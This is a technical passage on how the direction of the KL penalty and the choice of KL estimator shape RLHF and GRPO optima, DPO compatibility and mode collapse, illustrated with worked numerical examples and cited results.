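The forward KL gives a very strong training signal for a response that the policy generates too rarely, but almost none for a response it should never generate. The reverse KL does the opposite. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two, gives a moderate signal in both cases. Across thirteen tasks, Go and colleagues found no single best divergence, but Jensen–Shannon often struck a good balance. On many targets, training on Jensen–Shannon even produced a lower forward KL from the target than training on the forward KL itself. With unlimited samples and perfect optimisation, training on the forward KL would do at least as well by that measure,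 so the advantage must come from easier optimisation.

He and colleagues combine the forward direction with a moving reference. Their method, Dual-regularized Advantage Regression (DAR), penalises distance both from the initial policy π_0 and from the current policy π_t. With a share η of the penalty on π_0, the target for the next step is proportional to

π_0(y)^η π_t(y)^(1−η) exp( A(y)/β ),

where A(y) is the advantage. DAR fits this target by fine-tuning on samples from π_t with weights (π_0/π_t)^η exp(A/β). These weights leave out the normaliser, which differs between prompts, so prompts with a large normaliser count for more than they would in the forward KL.

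If every update were exact, repeated updates would converge to π_0(y) exp( r(y)/(ηβ) ), normalised, which is the ordinary target with a smaller coefficient, ηβ. In the running example with β = 1 and η = 0.5, C rises from 0.2 to 0.529 after one update, 0.685 after two, and 0.801 in the limit. Part of what He and colleagues describe as a wider search is therefore a weaker penalty. The weaker penalty isn't the only effect, because a version of PPO with both penalties also reached higher reward than standard PPO at the same KL. That version beat the initial policy in 88.4% of comparisons on a helpfulness task, against 80.9% for standard PPO. They report that DAR outperforms RLHF and online preference methods, but this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the direction because DAR also changes the reference.

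### Forward KL as the penalty

Turning the penalty round gives a different objective:

E_{y∼π}[ r(y) ] − β KL(π_ref || π) = E_{y∼π}[ r(y) ] + β E_{y∼π_ref}[ log π(y) ] + constant.

The penalty is now the supervised fine-tuning loss on the reference policy's own responses. Setting the derivative to zero under the constraint that probabilities sum to one gives r(y) + β π_ref(y)/π(y) = λ, and so

π(y) = β π_ref(y) / ( λ − r(y) ).

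The number λ must exceed the highest reward. The sum of the probabilities grows without bound as λ falls towards that reward and approaches zero as λ increases, so exactly one value of λ makes them sum to one. At β = 1, λ is 2.353 and the optimum is (0.212, 0.222, 0.566).

The last two columns of the next table add the gibberish response D from the previous section, which has a reference probability of one in a million and a mistaken reward of 3.

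| β | Reverse penalty (A, B, C) | Forward penalty (A, B, C) | D, reverse penalty | D, forward penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | (0.465, 0.308, 0.227) | (0.465, 0.307, 0.228) | 0.0001% | 0.0001% |
| 1 | (0.179, 0.292, 0.529) | (0.212, 0.222, 0.566) | 0.0007% | 48% |
| 0.1 | (0.000, 0.000, 1.000) | (0.025, 0.029, 0.946) | 9.9% | 95% |

The direction of the KL divergence makes little difference when the penalty is strong. When it is weak, the forward penalty keeps A and B from disappearing, because their probabilities shrink in proportion to β rather than exponentially. The forward penalty therefore preserves some probability for every response the reference model can produce, including the worst one.

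The forward penalty gives almost no protection against D. It penalises the policy for giving too little probability to the reference's responses, so moving half the probability to D adds little to the penalty as long as A, B and C keep a reasonable share. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) proves that the optimum can even include responses to which the reference gives zero probability, if they have a higher reward than anything the reference produces. A reverse penalty rules this out. A developer who worries about an exploitable reward model therefore has a reason to keep the reverse penalty, though in practice the policy would have to sample D before it could learn to favour it.

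GX-Chen and colleagues also prove that this objective is not equivalent to a forward KL to a fixed target distribution h, unless the reward is constant. The derivative of KL(h || π) with respect to π(y) is −h(y)/π(y). For this to match the derivative of the objective, h would need a term proportional to r(y)π(y), so it would change with the policy. Reversing the direction of the KL penalty is therefore different from reversing the divergence to π*.

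### Which penalties still allow DPO

DPO works because the unknown normaliser cancels between two responses. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Reverse KL*, asked which other penalties share this property. For a penalty of β E_{y∼π_ref}[ f(π/π_ref) ], the condition for the optimum is

r(y) = β f′( π(y)/π_ref(y) ) + λ − μ(y).

The term μ(y) enforces non-negative probabilities and can be nonzero only where π(y) = 0. If f′ is undefined at zero, as log u is, the optimum gives every response positive probability, so μ(y) is always zero. That leaves only λ, which cancels when two responses share a prompt. Wang and colleagues also require f′ to be invertible.

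| Penalty | f′(u), with u = π/π_ref | Does the constant cancel? |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | log u + 1 | Yes |
| Forward KL | −1/u | Yes |
| Jensen–Shannon | log( 2u/(1 + u) ) | Yes |
| α-divergence, index a between 0 and 1 | (1 − u^(−a))/a | Yes |
| Total variation | ½ if u > 1, otherwise −½ | No |
| χ² | 2(u − 1) | No |

The α-divergences interpolate between reverse KL (α = 0) and forward KL (α = 1). The χ² penalty fails on its own because the optimal policy can assign zero probability to some responses, so χPO adds a KL term.

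With a forward KL penalty, the implicit reward is −β π_ref(y)/π(y). At the optimum for β = 1, it equals −2.353, −1.353 and −0.353 for A, B and C, so B and C exceed A by 1 and 2, as they should. The resulting loss therefore agrees with reinforcement learning with the forward penalty under the same conditions in which DPO agrees with ordinary RLHF.

In a finite dataset, the forward version can encourage the probabilities of both responses to fall. Suppose the preferred response has kept its reference probability and the rejected one has lost half of its own. The difference in implicit reward is then 2β − β = β. If both probabilities now fall by nine tenths, the difference grows to 10β and the loss decreases. DPO's loss stays the same under such a common shift, so it permits the fall but does not encourage it.

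Wang and colleagues report that the choice of divergence shifts the balance between reward and diversity. Comparing divergences requires care because the same β can give penalties of different strengths. Near the reference, their Jensen–Shannon penalty is half as strong as the forward or reverse KL penalty at the same β. In the running example, the Jensen–Shannon optimum at β = 2 is (0.187, 0.244, 0.569), close to the forward-KL optimum at β = 1.

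### The gradient of a KL estimate

Reinforcement learning code estimates KL(π || π_ref) using responses sampled from the current policy. The three common estimators are k1, k2 and k3. The k3 estimator adds π_ref/π − 1 to the plain log-ratio, log(π/π_ref). This term has an expected value of zero under the policy, so it doesn't change the mean, and it usually reduces the variance.

Trouble starts when the code treats the estimate as a loss and differentiates it. Automatic differentiation holds the samples fixed and misses the fact that changing the policy also changes which responses it writes. For k3 this gives

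∇k3 = ( 1 − π_ref(y)/π(y) ) ∇ log π(y).

Averaged over the policy's samples, the first part vanishes, since ∇ log π(y) has mean zero. In the second part π cancels, which leaves

−Σ π_ref(y) ∇ log π(y) = ∇KL(π_ref || π).

Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, worked this out for all three estimates.

| Estimate | Value for one sample | Average gradient when used as a loss | Optimum with reward, β = 1 |
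|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | log( π/π_ref ) | Zero | Always C |
| k2 | ½ ( log( π/π_ref ) )² | ∇KL(π \|\| π_ref) | (0.179, 0.292, 0.529) |
| k3 | log( π/π_ref ) + π_ref/π − 1 | ∇KL(π_ref \|\| π) | (0.212, 0.222, 0.566) |

Of the three estimators, only k2 has the right gradient, even though it is also the only one whose value is biased. The penalty from k3 is a side effect of its variance-reducing term. Multiplying that term by five keeps the estimate's mean correct but makes the penalty five times as strong. In small tabular experiments, Tang and Munos confirmed that training with k3 converges to the forward-penalty optimum.

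GRPO, the standard algorithm for training reasoning models, uses k3 as a loss on each token. The policy generates the text before each token, whereas a true forward KL over responses would use text generated by the reference. Tang and Munos point out that the gradient of this token-level loss isn't the gradient of any standard divergence between whole responses. In the running example, with A and B sharing their first token, training with this loss converges to (0.177, 0.279, 0.544) at β = 1, which happens to be close to π*. At β = 0.1, the probability of C is 92.6%, compared with 99.99% under π*.

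Code can also subtract the estimate from the reward, without differentiating it. Placed there, k1 has the correct gradient, and this is what the earlier RLHF formula does. But k3 is then worse than biased. Its extra term contributes E_{y∼π}[ (π_ref/π) ∇ log π ], which equals −∇KL(π_ref || π), so the effective penalty is

KL(π || π_ref) − KL(π_ref || π).

When the policy is close to the reference, the two parts nearly cancel. Further away, their difference can fall without limit as the policy's probability of a response that the reference can produce approaches zero, so the objective has no maximum.

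Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) compared these placements in *A Comedy of Estimators* by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems. With k3 in the reward, training partly or completely collapsed at every β they tried. With k1 in the loss, it was sometimes unstable, probably because a gradient that averages zero still adds noise. Training was stable with k1 in the reward or k3 in the loss, and k1 in the reward performed better. At β = 0.05, its average relative advantage for Qwen was 6.2% on mathematics and 19.1% on science questions outside the training domain. For Llama, the advantages were 15.9% and 3.7%.

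In *EMA Policy Gradient*, Zhang and Ba (2026) disagree with Shah and colleagues about where the penalty belongs. A penalty in the reward attributes to each token all the divergence that follows it, which they say doesn't help when reasoning is long and rewards are reliable. They prefer a penalty on each token in the loss, with estimators corrected to give the right value and gradient. Both findings could hold, because Shah and colleagues capped responses at 1,024 tokens in their main experiments. Zhang and Ba's gains, such as 53.9% against 50.8% for GRPO on the competition problems in OlympiadBench, also involve a reference policy that moves during training.

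### Does reverse KL cause mode collapse?

Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers often improves a model's success rate on a single attempt but lowers its pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, when k is large. Many papers attribute this drop to a loss of variety in the model's answers, which they say occurs because reverse KL is mode-seeking.

GX-Chen and colleagues argue that the textbook picture doesn't apply to flexible models, because it describes a restricted family, such as a single bell curve fitted to a distribution with two peaks. A flexible model can reproduce both peaks, and then either direction of KL leads to the same target. The variety of the model's outputs therefore depends on whether the target itself is varied, and they show that it often isn't.

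Two correct solutions to a problem get the same reward, so the ratio of their probabilities is the same under the optimal policy π* as under the reference policy, for any β. If one solution is a thousand times more likely than the other under the reference, it is also a thousand times more likely under π*. Lowering β weakens the penalty for departing from the reference, but this only makes wrong answers less likely.

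A forward KL penalty also leaves the odds between responses with equal rewards the same as under the reference policy. Its optimum is β π_ref(y)/(λ − r(y)), and equal rewards give equal denominators. The same holds for every f-divergence penalty in the table that allows DPO, since each makes π/π_ref a function of the reward alone. Raising the entropy coefficient α above β does move the odds closer to even.

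Unequal rewards cause the opposite problem. With equal reference probabilities, a reward difference of 0.1 at β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a common setting, makes the better response about 10⁴³ times as likely. The optimum then puts nearly all the probability on a single response, so perfect optimisation would produce the collapse that people complain about.

### Rescaling the reward

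Since the objective specifies the wrong target, GX-Chen and colleagues change the objective. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), picks a threshold τ for a good response. Among the good responses in a batch it takes the one that the reference finds most likely, z, as an anchor. Every good response then receives the reward

r(z) + β [ log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y) ],

while the others keep their own. Substituted into the formula for π*, this cancels π_ref(y), so all good responses have the same target probability.

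When B and C are correct (reward 1) and A is wrong (reward 0), the anchor is B. C's reward rises to 1 + β log 1.5, and at β = 0.1 the target becomes an even split between B and C. This increase exactly cancels the difference between B's and C's reference probabilities only under the reverse KL penalty. Under a forward KL penalty, the same rewards give B 39% and C 56%.

The threshold discards differences in quality above it. With the original rewards (0, 1, 2), τ = 1 and β = 1, the target is (0.235, 0.383, 0.383), so C's probability falls from 0.529 to 0.383, the same as B's. Spreading probability evenly over all good strings would also favour long answers and answers that can be worded in many ways, as entropy bonuses do.

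The first test asked Qwen2.5-3B to output 1 or 2 at random, with a reward of one for either. All but one of the ordinary runs ended up producing only one of the numbers, usually 1, which the starting model favoured. Many of the MARA runs produced both about equally often. The ordinary runs collapsed further than the theory requires. Because both answers earn the same reward, the optimum keeps the starting model's odds and can't turn a preference for 1 into a preference for 2. Some of the collapse must therefore have come from how training proceeded, unless the starting model already wrote almost nothing but 1.

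A second test trained Qwen3-1.7B on open-ended chat with a learned reward model.

| Method | Training reward | Reward from a separate model | Semantic diversity | Distinct kinds of answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 10.94 | 1.17 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 14.80 | 1.32 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 15.56 | 1.28 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, reverse penalty | 15.42 | 1.45 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward penalty | 15.33 | 1.60 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

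The standard errors are about 0.1 for the separate reward and 0.25 for the last column, so the reverse version's advantage is within the noise, while the forward version's is clearer. Semantic diversity didn't improve on either baseline. In a third test, on generating drug-like molecules, MARA found slightly more unique high-scoring molecules than a strong baseline in all four comparisons (6,834 against 6,569 in one of them), and structural variety was similar.

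### The case against reverse KL

Two papers from 2026 still attribute problems to the reverse direction. *The Choice of Divergence* (Li et al., 2026) argues that it narrows the policy and makes the model lose earlier skills faster. The paper's method, DPH-RL, replaces the reverse KL penalty with a forward KL or Jensen–Shannon divergence computed on responses from the initial policy, so the model in effect keeps rehearsing those responses. On mathematics and database queries, with models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, DPH-RL beat GRPO both when the model had one attempt per problem and when it had many.

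The path towards the optimum might explain this. The optimum itself can't, because a forward penalty leaves the odds between correct answers unchanged. Suppose B and C are both correct and the policy has drifted to (0, 0.999, 0.001). The forward penalty pushes C's log-weight up with a force of β(0.2 − 0.001) = 0.199β. The reverse penalty's force includes C's current probability as a factor, so it is only 0.0065β, about thirty times smaller. An answer with probability near zero therefore recovers much faster under the forward penalty.

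If the GRPO baseline used the usual k3 loss, however, its penalty already worked in the forward direction on each token, and the only remaining difference would be the source of the samples. With k3, C appears once in a thousand responses and then carries a weight of 200, whereas the initial policy writes it a fifth of the time. That is a good reason to rehearse on stored responses, but we can conclude little from it about reverse KL.

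The other paper, *Beyond Mode Collapse* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), treats GRPO as the limit of reward plus an entropy bonus as the bonus goes to zero, and concludes that GRPO minimises a reverse KL to a single best response. But the forward KL to a single response has the same optimum, so this argument points to the missing entropy bonus rather than the direction of the KL.

Distribution-Matching Policy Optimization (DMPO) adds a term to GRPO's loss. For each group of sampled responses, it computes a target share p_i proportional to exp(r_i/α) and a policy share q_i proportional to the exponential of the average log-probability per token. It penalises the mean of (p_i − q_i)². The DMPO paper presents this term as an approximation to forward KL, but a squared difference is symmetric in p and q, so it has no forward or reverse direction.

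The DMPO paper also claims that matching the shares makes the policy proportional to exp(r/α), but the averaging over tokens prevents this. For two responses of 100 tokens whose rewards differ by α, matching the shares would make the better one e¹⁰⁰ times as likely, not e times. When rewards are equal, the term evens out the likelihood per token, regardless of the reference probabilities. In that case DMPO changes the target, much as MARA does, whereas a penalty towards the reference would not.

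DMPO was tested on hard combinatorial problems, such as finding short routes, where many answers are valid but few are nearly optimal. It scored 43.9% on a measure of solution quality, compared with 40.1% for GRPO. When the problems were presented as images, it scored 43.1%, compared with 38.4% for GRPO. Its gains in mathematical reasoning were about 2%. These results are stronger evidence for matching a broader target than for using a particular direction of KL.

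Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, put the blame on the reward term. For a policy with a separate log-weight for every outcome, exact gradient ascent on average reward changes the odds between outcomes i and j according to

d/dt log( p_i/p_j ) = p_i a_i − p_j a_j,

where a is the advantage. If both outcomes are equally good, the more common one still gains faster. Starting from the reference with B and C correct, their odds grow from 1.5 to nearly 5 by the time A has fallen to 1%. Every mixture of B and C is optimal here, so the drift comes entirely from the training path. It could account for the part of the collapse in the 1-or-2 task that the optimum doesn't explain.

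KL regularisation can prevent the collapse, although Sinha and colleagues call it unavoidable even then. With a KL penalty, the advantages in the equation become penalised advantages, which are all zero at π*. The drift therefore stops at π* and reverses if the policy overshoots. When β is small, this restoring force is weak and may have no noticeable effect in a short or noisy run.

The correction divides each reward by the outcome's current frequency, which leads to probabilities proportional to the rewards. On a small grid with four equally good regions, the corrected method recovered all four, while GRPO converged to one despite an entropy bonus. The method suits rewards with a natural zero. Rewards fitted to preferences have no natural zero, so the equivalent rewards (0, 1, 2) and (1, 2, 3) would give different policies, (0, 0.333, 0.667) and (0.167, 0.333, 0.5). The correction also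 requires outcomes that repeat, such as final answers, because it has no effect if every sampled text is different and so has the same frequency.
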